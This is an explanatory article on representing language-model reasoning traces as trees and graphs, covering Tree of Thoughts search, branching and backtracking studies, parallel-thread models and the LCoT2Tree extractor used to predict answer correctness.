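# Chain-of-thought reasoning represented as trees of segments

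## Reasoning traces, segments, trees and graphs

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long stretch of working before they answer. This working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, mixes calculations, plans, guesses, second thoughts and checks, and can run to many pages.

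Since 2023, researchers have represented reasoning traces as trees, and later as more general graphs. Each node is a short stretch of the trace, and each link records how one stretch relates to another. Some researchers want to predict whether an answer is right, while others want to find where an argument went wrong or choose between several attempts at the same question.

### Why the trace is flat

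At each step the model takes the question and everything it has written so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. If q is the question and t₁, t₂, … are the tokens, the probability of a whole trace is a product of terms of the form

P(tₖ | q, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁).

Each token in a reasoning trace depends on all the text before it, including guesses the model has already abandoned. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason the computation is hard to break down. The traces they studied, 20 answers by a mid-sized reasoning model to difficult mathematics questions, averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

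Software stores the trace as one flat sequence, in the order the model wrote it. This is enough for generation, because the text is all the model carries forward from one token to the next (programs cache internal values for speed, but they could recompute those values from the text). The argument is harder for a reader to follow, because the sequence doesn't mark which earlier line a step builds on or where the model dropped one approach and went back to another. *Playing Psychic* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) calls the flat token sequence "a poor abstraction" for analysis, since models explore alternatives, refine partial ideas and backtrack.

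### Segments and relations

A segment is a stretch of the trace that the analyst treats as one indivisible step, and research groups choose segments of different lengths. Bogdan and colleagues use sentences, which are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, also start from sentences but split one when its clauses have different functions. For example, they split "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" into a calculation and a plan to verify it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, use longer segments that contain no logical turn, and look for turns at phrases such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". The same trace can therefore yield quite different numbers of nodes, which matters when comparing the sizes of two trees.

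A relation is a labelled link between two segments. Fang and colleagues use three labels (continuation, contrast and rephrasing), while Lee and colleagues use fourteen. Most of this work focuses on one relation, backtracking, which means leaving a line of reasoning and resuming from an earlier point.

Segments and relations together make a graph. The graph is a tree if one node, the root, has no parent and every other node has exactly one, so a tree of n nodes has n − 1 links. A node's depth is the number of links between it and the root, and the tree's depth is that of its deepest node. A node's branching factor is the number of its children, and nodes with the same parent are siblings. In a directed acyclic graph (DAG), links also run one way and never form a loop, but a node may have several parents.

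### A worked example

Take this problem: a rectangle has perimeter 20 and area 24; find its longer side. Suppose a model writes the following trace, here with its segments numbered:

(1) x+y=10. (2) xy=24. (3) Try 5 and 5: 25, no. (4) Wait, try 7 and 3: 21, no. (5) Try 6 and 4: 24, yes. (6) Check: 2(6+4)=20. (7) The longer side is 6.

That is the flat form. The only relation in it is "comes next", so as a graph it is a chain, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 7. With the problem statement as the root, one reasonable tree looks like this:

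```
0  Problem: perimeter 20, area 24; find the longer side
└─ 1  x+y=10
   └─ 2  xy=24
      ├─ 3  Try 5 and 5: 25, no
      ├─ 4  Wait, try 7 and 3: 21, no    [backtracking]
      └─ 5  Try 6 and 4: 24, yes         [backtracking]
         └─ 6  Check: 2(6+4)=20          [verification]
            └─ 7  The longer side is 6
```

Links without a label are continuations. Segments 3, 4 and 5 are siblings, three attempts from the same starting point. Segments 3 and 4 are failed branches, which the trace abandons. The tree has depth 5, while the chain under the same root has depth 7. Segment 2 has a branching factor of 3, and the average over the five nodes that have children is 1.4. Segment 5 backtracks just as segment 4 does, but without the word "Wait". A program that split the text only at that word would merge segments 4 and 5.

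The tree also misrepresents some dependencies. Segment 5 depends on both segment 1 and segment 2: the pair 6 and 4 is a candidate because it adds up to 10, and it succeeds because it multiplies to 24. But a tree allows segment 5 only one parent. In the drawing above, segment 1 is its grandparent only because segment 2 is placed under segment 1. That placement is logically wrong, since the area equation comes straight from the problem and would hold whatever the perimeter was. Making segments 1 and 2 siblings under the problem would be more accurate, but segment 5 would then have to be placed under one of them and lose its link to the other.

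A DAG avoids the choice by giving segment 5 a link from each, and it does the same for segments 3 and 4. This need also arises outside toy problems. In the graphs that Lee and colleagues extracted from real traces, the average segment had between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming links.

### Three meanings of "reasoning tree"

The literature uses the phrase "reasoning tree", or something close to it, for three different objects.

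One is a search that a program runs, as in Tree of Thoughts (2023), where a controlling program asks a language model for candidate next steps, has them rated, and decides which to pursue. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as imposing structure while the model is reasoning. For the rectangle, the program would store 5 and 5, 7 and 3, and 6 and 4 as separate entries. The program builds the tree, so nobody has to infer it afterwards. The branches can also be kept separate, so the model need not see that 5 and 5 failed when it works on 6 and 4.

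Another kind of tree describes a finished text. The model writes one continuous trace, then an extractor, which is a program or a second language model, divides it into segments and assigns the relations between them. The drawing above and the trees of Jiang and colleagues and of Fang and colleagues are of this kind. Such a tree can be a good or bad reading of the text, and two careful readers may disagree about it. It does not establish how the model arrived at the words.

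Links between segments can also represent what influenced what inside the model. Bogdan and colleagues test for influence experimentally, for instance by blocking the model's attention to one sentence and measuring how far the probabilities of later tokens shift. The resulting map of effects generally won't be a tree in the strict sense.

The rectangle example shows how much a map of influence could differ from a description of the text. In the text, segments 3 and 4 are dead ends that no later segment builds on. But 5 and 5 gave a product slightly too large, and 7 and 3 gave one too small, so the right pair had to lie between them. A model may well have used this to arrive at 6 and 4. If it did, a map of influence would have strong links from the two failed branches to the successful one, even though no such connection appears in the text.

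There is some evidence that the relations between segments in the text differ from the influence segments have on one another inside the model. Lee and colleagues tested how well attention-blocking influence scores recovered the text relations in traces by the reasoning model QwQ-32B on competition mathematics. The scores beat random guessing but were not significantly better than linking each segment to the ones nearest before it. Language models had assigned the text relations, so extraction errors may account for part of the mismatch. Still, it would be unwise to read a tree of the text as a diagram of the model's internal workings.

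### Older models for the idea

Psychologists drew trees of people's reasoning half a century before anyone did so for language models. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon studied problem solving by asking people to think aloud and analysing the transcripts. Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the diagram used in this work, the problem behavior graph, and credit the theory behind it to Newell and Simon. Each node is a state of knowledge, such as knowing that the letter D stands for 5 in a puzzle where letters replace digits. Each branch is an operator, the mental step that turned one state into the next. If the person returns to a state, the analyst draws a new node, so the diagram keeps the order of events. The diagram has a tree shape because people who run into a contradiction drop what led to it and resume from an earlier state.

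Waterman and Newell were trying to automate the analysis. Their program took a transcript divided into "topic segments", each concerned with a single matter, and produced the problem behavior graph. It closely resembles present-day extractors, with the large difference that the graph's nodes are states of the person's knowledge, while the nodes of a trace tree are pieces of text. So the program filled in steps the person had never voiced, on the principle that any piece of knowledge must have come from some operator. It used the transcript as evidence for a claim about the thinker, which makes the problem behavior graph closer to a map of influence than to a description of the words.

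Rhetorical Structure Theory, from linguistics, represents a text as a tree whose nodes are stretches of the text itself. Mann introduced the theory in *Discourse Structures for Text Generation* (1984) and then developed it with Sandra Thompson. *Rhetorical Structure Theory* (Mann and Thompson, 1986) treats the text's units, normally no smaller than independent clauses, as the leaves of a tree that covers the whole text. Higher up, each stretch of text divides into a nucleus, the more essential part, and one or more satellites that stand in a named relation to it.

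The definitions of the relations depend on the reader. A satellite counts as Evidence, for example, only if the reader might doubt the claim in the nucleus, finds the satellite credible, and believes the claim more after reading the satellite. The check in segment 6 of the rectangle trace could count as Evidence for segment 5. Mann and Thompson acknowledge that the analyst judges what is plausible rather than what is certain, and the same is surely true for relations in reasoning traces.

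The theory fits traces imperfectly. Lee and colleagues point out that verification is rare in the well-organised prose that linguists designed such schemes for. They also note that parts of a finished article often depend on what comes later, whereas each part of a trace, like improvised speech, depends only on what came before. Rhetorical trees also do not allow links to cross, and following that rule would mean removing about 42.6 percent of the links in Lee and colleagues' data.

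Entailment trees come from research on explaining answers. In *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021), trained annotators built 1,840 of them for school science questions, taking about 20 minutes per question. The leaves are known facts, the root is the question and its answer restated as one claim, and every statement in between must follow from its children. The trees average 7.6 statements and 3.2 inference steps, and a typical step combines two facts into a conclusion.

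Because the conclusion sits at the root, a step can have two premises. Segments 1 and 2 would both be children of segment 5. But a fact that supports two different conclusions needs either two parents or a second copy. An entailment tree for the rectangle also has no place for segments 3 and 4, since a failed guess entails nothing about the answer. The format suited Dalvi and colleagues, who wanted to show how an answer follows from facts, but it is unsuitable for studying the detours a model took before reaching the answer.

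They also trained a language model to produce the trees, which required writing each tree as a flat string, from the leaves up to the root. In a simplified version of their notation, the core of the rectangle solution would be "1 & 2 -> 5; 5 -> 7". A flat sequence can therefore represent a tree if the writer marks the links, though ordinary reasoning traces mostly leave them unmarked.

### Tools for testing the structures

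Researchers usually test whether a tree or DAG of a trace is useful by predicting from its structure whether the final answer is correct. Many use a graph neural network (GNN), a learned model that takes nodes and links as input. Each node starts with a few numbers, such as its position in the trace. In each round, the network updates a node's numbers using those of the nodes linked to it, and at the end it combines all the nodes' numbers into one prediction. Banfi and colleagues give their network none of the words of the trace, so its predictions must come from the arrangement of the segments and the labels on the links.

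The obvious comparison for a GNN is a length baseline, which predicts whether a trace is correct from its length alone. Jiang and colleagues fit theirs by logistic regression, which gives an estimated probability of correctness. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, found that the median incorrect trace was longer than the median correct one on all four of its benchmarks, by factors of 1.33 to 4.79, although the lengths of correct and incorrect traces overlapped substantially. Long traces also tend to make large trees, so a GNN could do fairly well just by detecting size, and its score means little without the length baseline for comparison.

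A predictor can be used for best-of-N selection, in which the model answers the same question N times, the predictor scores each answer, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. With N = 5, a GNN would rate five separate traces about the rectangle and return the answer from the trace it rated highest. Selection cannot produce a correct answer if all N answers are wrong.

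## Tree of Thoughts: a tree built while the model reasons

In early 2023, before language models wrote long reasoning traces, people usually got them to work step by step with chain-of-thought prompting. The user showed the model a few worked solutions, or just asked for intermediate steps, and the model wrote one short chain ending in an answer. Nothing in this set-up helped the model recover from a bad first step. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran the model inside a search program that could abandon a step and try another. They borrowed the idea from early work on problem solving by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw.

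### How the search works

Each node of the tree is a state s = [x, z₁, …, zᵢ], where x is the problem and the z's are the "thoughts" on the path from the root. Each thought is a stretch of text that serves as one step. To use the method on a new kind of problem, someone has to make four decisions first.

The first is the size of a thought. It should be small enough for the model to produce varied candidates and large enough for it to judge whether a candidate helps. A single token is too small to judge, and a whole book is too large to generate well. Yao and colleagues chose the segments before the model started, using one equation per thought for arithmetic puzzles, one word for crosswords and a short plan for a writing task.

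The program can get candidate thoughts in two ways. It can send the model the same state several times and collect independent replies, which works when thoughts are long and the replies are likely to differ. For short thoughts, asking for a list of possible next steps in a single reply works better, because the steps already listed are in the model's context and it can avoid repeating them.

The model also rates the states, and these ratings only have to be good enough to guide the search. It can rate each state separately, with a number or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", or compare several and vote for the most promising. Yao and colleagues used votes for the writing task because a draft's coherence is hard to score in isolation.

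The last choice is the search algorithm. Breadth-first search extends every state it currently holds by one thought and keeps the best b of the results. If Sₜ₋₁ is the set of states held after step t − 1, one round is

S′ₜ = { [s, z] : s in Sₜ₋₁, z a candidate for s }, and Sₜ = the b highest-rated states in S′ₜ.

Depth-first search follows the most promising state downwards until it reaches an answer or the rating falls to a set threshold. If the rating falls that low, the program discards everything below that state, returns to the state's parent and tries the next candidate. The program does this backtracking regardless of what the model writes.

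### A puzzle worked through two levels

In the Game of 24, a player must make 24 from four given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. One of Yao and colleagues' examples is 4, 9, 10 and 13. Each thought is an equation that replaces two numbers with their result, so every puzzle takes three steps.

Suppose the program searches breadth-first and keeps two states at each level (Yao and colleagues kept five). The proposals and ratings below are made up for illustration:

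```
4 9 10 13
├─ 13−9=4      left: 4 4 10      sure
│  ├─ 10−4=6      left: 4 6      sure
│  ├─ 4+4=8       left: 8 10     impossible
│  └─ 4×4=16      left: 10 16    impossible
├─ 4+9=13      left: 10 13 13    maybe
│  ├─ 13+13=26    left: 10 26    impossible
│  └─ 13−10=3     left: 3 13     impossible
└─ 9×13=117    left: 4 10 117    impossible   [pruned]
```

At the first level, the model proposes three equations and rates the numbers each one leaves. For the first, it tries a few combinations and finds that 4 × (10 − 4) = 24. For the second, it finds no solution with 10, 13 and 13, but the numbers are about the right size, so it answers "maybe". The third leaves 117 among the numbers, and they look too big. The program keeps the first two states and never extends the third.

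The second level has five candidates, and only the pair 4 and 6 can still make 24. The "maybe" was wrong, since no combination of 10, 13 and 13 gives 24, but the mistake led to only a few extra calls to the model. (The published algorithm always keeps b states, so it would keep one of the "impossible" candidates as its second state. Yao and colleagues suggest dropping such states to save money.) A third step, 4 × 6 = 24, finishes the puzzle, and the model writes out (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24.

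A single chain that started with 4 + 9 could not have solved the puzzle. About 60 percent of the chains that GPT-4 wrote for these puzzles had failed by the end of the first equation.

### The original experiments

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 in May 2023 on 100 fairly hard puzzles from a website that ranks puzzles by how long people take to solve them. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 solved 4 percent. Tree of Thoughts solved 74 percent when it kept five states per level, and 45 percent when it kept one.

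The comparison people usually quote, 74 percent against 4 percent, is lopsided because the search generated about 5,500 tokens per puzzle, while a single chain took fewer than 70. A fairer comparison is with a hundred chains per puzzle, which come to about 6,700 tokens. Taking the most common answer among the hundred solved only 9 percent of puzzles. Counting a puzzle as solved if any of the hundred was right gave 49 percent. This assumes someone can recognise the right answer, which is a mild assumption here, since checking an equation is trivial. Even against that figure, the tree search solved 25 percentage points more with a similar number of tokens, though it cost $0.74 per puzzle against $0.47.

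Yao and colleagues reported token counts and dollar costs but not the number of model calls, which can be roughly estimated from their settings. The program requests proposals once at the first level and up to five times at each of the next two, for up to 11 requests. If each returned eight candidates, there would be 88 states to rate, and the model rated each state three times, for 264 ratings. Most of the work in such a search therefore goes into rating steps rather than proposing them.

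Even so, good proposals mattered more than good ratings. The success rate was 64 percent when GPT-4 made the proposals and GPT-3.5 rated them, and 31 percent when the roles were reversed. It fell to 19 percent when the weaker GPT-3.5 did both.

The crossword experiment, on 20 small puzzles, is more informative about backtracking. Depth-first search got 60 percent of the words right and solved four puzzles completely, while chain-of-thought prompting got under 16 percent of the words. When Yao and colleagues removed backtracking, the share of correct words dropped to 20 percent. Removing pruning also worsened overall performance, but the unpruned search reached the correct solution in four puzzles, three of which the pruned search could not solve within its limit of 100 steps. GPT-4 had rated correct states "impossible" because it did not recognise rare words such as "agend". A pruned branch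 is therefore one that the model rated badly, and it may still be correct.

These results reflect the models available at the time. The tasks were chosen because GPT-4 did poorly on them, and each had its own hand-written prompts. On grade-school mathematics questions, where chain-of-thought prompting already scored 86 percent, a simple version of the tree search scored 90 percent.

### Merging thoughts and forgetting them

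*Graph of Thoughts*, which Besta and colleagues published later in 2023, allows a thought to have more than one parent. The controlling program can merge several thoughts into one, for instance by combining partial results from different branches. This addresses the problem with segment 5 of the rectangle example, but the program has to keep track of more links.

*Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Teng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that instead aims to carry as little history as possible. A program asks a model to split a question into subquestions and mark which ones need the answers to others, which produces a DAG. Subquestions that don't depend on others can be solved immediately, and their answers become given facts. The model then rewrites whatever remains as a new, self-contained question with the same answer as the original, and the program discards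 the rest.

For example, the question of which of two authors was born first has two independent subquestions, one for each birth year, and a comparison that depends on both. After one round, the question might become "Which is earlier, 1903 or 1917?" The program repeats the cycle at most as many times as the length of the longest path in the first graph. Teng and colleagues report that the small model GPT-4o-mini scored 80.6 with this method on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. That was 10.6 points above the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The method depends on each rewritten question having the same answer as the last. A bad rewrite is hard to repair once the earlier steps are discarded, so the program also has a model compare the answers before and after the rewrite.

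### Search written out as one sequence

In all these methods, an outside program decides where to branch and when to go back. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could do this itself if its training text included the search and its mistakes. They used Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 where the target can be any number in a range.

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example of the format, in which the numbers 2, 3 and 5 must be combined to make 10. A depth-first search first multiplies 2 by 5, which leaves 3 and 10. Those give 13 or 7, so the search returns to the start. It then multiplies 2 by 3, which leaves 5 and 6, and gets 11 or 1. It returns to the start again, adds 2 and 3, and finds 5 + 5 = 10. The training text lists these steps in order, including a line for every failed check and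 every return to an earlier node. The text is a flat sequence, but it names the nodes, so a simple program could rebuild the tree exactly.

Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 searches with 12 simple hand-written strategies, and only about 57 percent of the searches found a solution. They trained one small model from scratch on these searches and another on the shortest correct solutions to the same problems. The first model solved 51 percent of new problems and the second solved 26 percent, even though the second had more correct examples to learn from. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the models trained on searches solved 36 percent of a set of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

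Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 then made this behaviour common. Their developers trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for traces that end in good answers, and the resulting traces contain trial, error and backtracking in everyday prose. *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 tries to make 24 from the numbers 6, 9, 9 and 10. It tries 10 × (9 − 6) − 9 and gets 21, tries 9 × (10 − 6) − 9 and gets 27, and makes several more attempts before it reaches 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9 = 24. It then looks for a simpler solution. The model explores possible solutions much as a Tree of Thoughts search does, but no program prompted it for candidates or rated them.

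Program-run branching continued after this change in a lighter form. In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), a program lets a reasoning model write one trace, picks a promising point in it and samples alternative continuations from there. This did about as well as sampling complete traces from the beginning and taking a vote, and used 7 to 30 percent fewer tokens.

### Backtracking or starting again

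A model that backtracks inside one trace uses tokens on failed attempts, when it could use the same compute for several fresh attempts. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches with equal compute on Countdown and hard Sudoku puzzles. For each game, they trained one small model on depth-first searches and another on correct solutions alone. The first model wrote a single long search, while the second wrote many short solutions and got credit for a puzzle if any of them was correct.

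Parallel attempts worked better on Countdown, while backtracking worked better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues trace part of the difference to the depth of the search tree, which is three steps in Countdown and several dozen in a Sudoku with 60 empty cells. The quality of the searches used as training data also mattered. Depth-first search solved only 57 percent of the Countdown problems, and the model trained to imitate it learned to search just as inefficiently. Making that model larger did not improve its results. The search used for Sudoku solved nearly every puzzle, so a model could gain more by imitating it.

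Gandhi and colleagues found that training on searches beat training on solutions, which seems to contradict the Countdown result. But they gave each model one attempt per problem, and a written-out search contains many attempts. When the solution-only model could also try many times, it outperformed the model trained on searches.

After reinforcement learning, the Countdown model that backtracked improved at every budget and reached nearly 70 percent, well above the search it had learned from. The model that did not backtrack got much better at finding the answer in one attempt, but its attempts grew so alike that sampling more of them hardly helped. Qin and colleagues used tiny models with no general training and puzzles whose answers are trivial to check, so the numbers are weak evidence about large reasoning models, though the dependence on the task probably carries over.

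### Models that write their own branches

Since 2025 several groups have trained models to mark the branches of their reasoning as they write, so that software can act on the tree while it grows, in some cases to save memory. In *Beyond Context Limits*, Luo, Morgan and colleagues (2025) trained the Thread Inference Model to write its reasoning as nested tasks. Each task has a thought, an optional list of subtasks and a conclusion. Soon after a list of subtasks is complete, the software deletes their text from the model's working memory and leaves the conclusion of the parent task. Deletion cut peak memory by more than half on all six benchmarks and made little difference to accuracy. On 500 competition problems, the model scored 69.0 percent with deletion and 69.6 without. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 questions, deletion raised the score from 40.0 to 46.7 percent, a difference of two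 questions.

Others try to save time by writing several branches at once. In *Multiverse*, Yang, An and colleagues (2025) examined long traces from DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model and judged that over 98 percent contained stretches that did not depend on each other. They had a language model rewrite 1,000 traces into a plan that splits the work, separate paths, and a conclusion that draws on all the paths. The rewriting removed words like "Alternatively", which make sense only if the reader has seen the previous path. A model trained on the rewritten traces scored 53.8 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 54.6 percent for one trained on the sequential versions.

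*ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest test of the idea because it compares its model with a sequential one trained with the same reinforcement learning. The model, based on the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model Qwen3-8B, writes ordinary text until it identifies work that it can split. It then writes a numbered outline and stops. A controlling program sends one request per outline item, all at once, and the model writes a "thread" for each without access to the others. When every thread is finished, the program joins their texts and the model continues from the joined text. This can happen many times in a trace, but a thread cannot split again, so the tree never has more than one level of branching at any point.

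Training began with GPT-5 marking and lightly rewriting existing traces. Out of 53,000 traces, this yielded 959 good examples. After learning from them the model produced about 17,500 correct branching traces of its own, which became the next round of training data. Reinforcement learning came last. A wrong answer earned nothing, and a correct one earned

1 + min(0.5 η, 0.2), where η = 1 − L_longest / L_total.

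L_total is the number of tokens in the whole trace. L_longest is the number of tokens on the longest path through it, counting only the longest thread wherever the trace splits. If a correct trace has 20,000 tokens and its longest path has 15,000, then η is 0.25 and the bonus is 0.125. The cap keeps the bonus small, so the model gains little by trading accuracy for speed.

Across six mathematics benchmarks, the branching model averaged 71.9 percent and the sequential one 72.2. The branching model's longest path averaged 13,200 tokens, compared with 15,100 for the sequential traces. The average speed-up per problem was 1.22, ranging from 1.03 on AIME 2025 to 1.53 on Minerva Math, where many questions contain separate calculations. In a hardware test with 50 problems, four graphics processors working in parallel were only 1.14 times as fast as one working sequentially. The accuracy is more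 interesting for the study of reasoning traces, because the model lost almost no accuracy when its branches were generated without access to one another. But the model had learned to split where the parts were independent, so the result does not show that the rest of a trace could be split without losing accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues extended this design in Parason, which allows branches inside branches. It distinguishes subtasks, which are parts of a problem that all need solving, from trials, which are rival attempts of which perhaps one will work. They classed 68.5 percent of the parallelisable steps in DeepSeek-R1's traces on mathematics problems as trials, and 73.8 percent on the harder questions of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. Yang and colleagues had divided DeepSeek-R1's branches in a similar way and put only about a fifth in the class corresponding to trials. The two groups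 used different questions and counted different units, which may explain some of the gap. The gap is still large for traces from a single model, which suggests that the shape of a tree can depend a lot on who draws it.

Parason's headline speed-up of about 1.7 is the total number of tokens divided by the number on the longest path. It measures how much of the model's output could be generated in parallel and does not compare the model with a sequential one.

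Zhang and colleagues also show DeepSeek-R1's trace for the 24 puzzle converted to their branching format, and the conversion changes the reasoning. In the original, the model finds a solution that works and then looks for a simpler one. In the branching version, "look for simpler alternatives" is one of three subtasks that start at the same time, before the model has a solution to compare alternatives with.

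### What one branch can see of another

When a program runs the search, it controls the model's input. In Tree of Thoughts, when the model extends a state s, its input contains only the problem and the thoughts on the path to s. If it is working on 4, 4 and 10, its input does not include the failed attempts with 10, 13 and 13. In a single reasoning trace, the model makes the fifth attempt with the four failed ones still in its input.

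There are arrangements in between:

| Method | What the model can see while it writes a branch |
|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, independent candidates | The path from the root |
| Yao and colleagues, listed candidates | The path, and candidates already listed at the same node |
| Yang and colleagues; Lian and colleagues | Everything before the split; the other branches only after they rejoin |
| Luo and colleagues | The path and the conclusions of earlier tasks, but few of their details |
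| Gandhi and colleagues; ordinary reasoning traces | Everything written earlier, including all failed branches |

*Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) describes another compromise, in which the model writes an attempt and then its outcome, and the software deletes the attempt. *Second Thought* (2026) mentions systems that loosen the separation in the opposite direction, by letting parallel branches share the stored internal values a model uses to read earlier text.

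Whether a branch benefits from seeing its siblings seems to depend on what their failures reveal. In the rectangle problem, the two failed guesses bracketed the right one. In the Game of 24, knowing that 10, 13 and 13 cannot make 24 doesn't help a model judge 4, 4 and 10. *TSLM* (Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026) gives some evidence for the second case. Kim and colleagues trained a model to list the possible next steps at each node and mark the dead ends, while a program copied each live branch into a separate context. The model could see a node's ancestors and earlier siblings, but not those siblings' descendants. It solved every Game of 24 puzzle in the test, while a model trained to write the whole search as one flat sequence solved 47 percent. On grade-school mathematics questions, where no program can list all the possible steps for training, the gap was much smaller, at 61.6 against 55.9 percent.

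Reasoning models also think less when their previous solutions are in context, and sometimes repeat a solution word for word, according to *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

The difference also affects how to read a missing link between two siblings. If the siblings in a Tree of Thoughts search came from independent samples, the missing link means that neither text could have influenced the other. The search still rates them against each other, but only to decide which one to keep. In a tree that an extractor recovers from a finished trace, a missing link means only that the extractor found no relation between the siblings in the text. The model still had the earlier sibling in its context while it wrote the later one.

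## LCoT2Tree: a tree recovered from a finished trace

Jiang and colleagues wrote LCoT2Tree ("long chain-of-thought to tree"), an extractor that recovers a tree from a finished trace. They wanted to know whether the shape of a trace predicts a correct answer better than its length does.

### From text to tree

LCoT2Tree works in five stages:

1. **Sketch.** DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, reads the whole trace and lists its main steps in order. The prompt tells it to leave out backtracking and rechecks, and to keep only steps that are free of errors and move the argument forward.
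2. **Split.** A program cuts the trace at cue phrases such as "Wait", "Alternatively", "Hmm" and "Let me verify". Jiang and colleagues call the resulting segments "thoughts".
3. **Assign.** DeepSeek-V3 matches each thought to one or more steps of the sketch. The prompt asks it to look for the same underlying calculation, even with different numbers, so a failed attempt at step 3 can still count as step 3.
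4. **Label.** DeepSeek-V3 compares each thought with the one just before it and labels it as continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification. A trace with N thoughts needs N − 1 of these comparisons.
5. **Build.** A program adds the thoughts to the tree one at a time, in the order the model wrote them.

The program uses two rules to place a new thought. Let s be the first sketch step assigned to the thought, and t the step of the node the program added last.

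- If s > t, the new node becomes a child of the last node.
- If s ≤ t, the program goes back to the most recent node at step s − 1 and starts a new branch there.

A thought that covers several steps becomes one node per step. The rules determine where the first node goes, and each later node is a child of the one before it.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with thought 8, which maps to steps 1, 2 and 3. The last node already in the tree belongs to thought 7 and is at step 3. Since thought 8 starts at step 1, which is not greater than 3, the program looks for the most recent node at step 0, which is the root. It attaches the first node of thought 8 there, the second below the first, and the third below the second. This new branch shows that the model went back to the beginning and worked through the first three steps again.

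The rectangle problem shows what the procedure loses. The only cue phrase in that trace is "Wait", so the program would find just two thoughts: A, which runs from the first equation to the failed guess of 5 and 5, and B, which contains everything after that. A plausible sketch has four steps: write the sum, write the product, find a pair that fits both, and state the longer side. Thought A covers steps 1 to 3 and thought B covers steps 3 and 4. With the problem as the root, the tree would be:

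```
step 0  Problem
└─ step 1  A: x+y=10
   └─ step 2  A: xy=24
      ├─ step 3  A: try 5 and 5
      └─ step 3  B: try 7 and 3, then 6 and 4, then check   [exploration]
         └─ step 4  B: the longer side is 6
```

Two thoughts have become five nodes, and the failed guess of 7 and 3 is in the same node as the successful one. The label "exploration" is also slightly misleading, because it describes how B relates to the previous thought, which ended with 5 and 5, but in the tree it is on the link between B and xy = 24.

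A node's depth is the number of its sketch step, so it measures progress through the sketch. In the rectangle tree, this happens to equal the number of links from the root. But if a thought jumped from step 1 to step 4, its node would have depth 4 and be only two links from the root. A second attempt at step 4 would then have no step-3 node to go back to, and the two rules don't cover that case. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), which adapts LCoT2Tree, avoids the problem by going back along the current branch to the nearest node at any earlier step.

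### Predicting whether the answer is right

Jiang and colleagues tested the trees on traces from five reasoning models of early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-32B (a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output), QwQ-32B, Seed-1.5-Thinking-pro and Grok-3-mini-beta. The questions came from four benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in many subjects). For each model and benchmark, they collected 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect responses, so guessing would score 50 percent. They trained the predictors on four fifths of the responses and tested them on the rest.

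The baseline was a logistic regression on the number of tokens in the response. Its competitor was a small GNN that received the tree, with the function labels on the links, and five numbers for each node:

- the position of its thought in the trace
- its depth
- the number of tokens used so far
- its number of children
- a running count of nodes at the same depth

The table shows the GNN's accuracy gain over the length baseline, in percentage points. The average includes a fifth dataset, which mixes the four benchmarks.

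| Model | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-32B | 6.68 | 3.29 | 0.62 | 12.46 | 5.58 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.81 | 6.46 | 1.75 | 14.58 | 5.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.36 | 3.99 | 0.05 | 12.85 | 4.69 |
| Seed-1.5-Thinking-pro | 2.59 | 4.97 | 1.33 | 7.23 | 3.89 |
| Grok-3-mini-beta | 11.87 | 5.31 | 1.58 | 15.21 | 8.27 |

The GNN predicted correctness more accurately than length did in every comparison, but its lead depended heavily on the benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, length was a poor predictor, with 55 to 64 percent accuracy, while the GNN reached 71 to 76 percent. On LiveCodeBench, length alone reached 76 to 85 percent, and the GNN added very little. Its gain of 0.05 points for DeepSeek-R1 is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

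### How much of the gain comes from the tree

Some of the GNN's advantage may come from making better use of response length rather than from the tree. The logistic regression uses length alone, so it can only set a cutoff and predict that responses on one side are correct and those on the other are wrong. If very short and very long responses both tended to be wrong, it couldn't capture that pattern. The GNN is more flexible, and its inputs include a running token count, so it has the length too. A fairer baseline would have been an equally flexible model given only the length.

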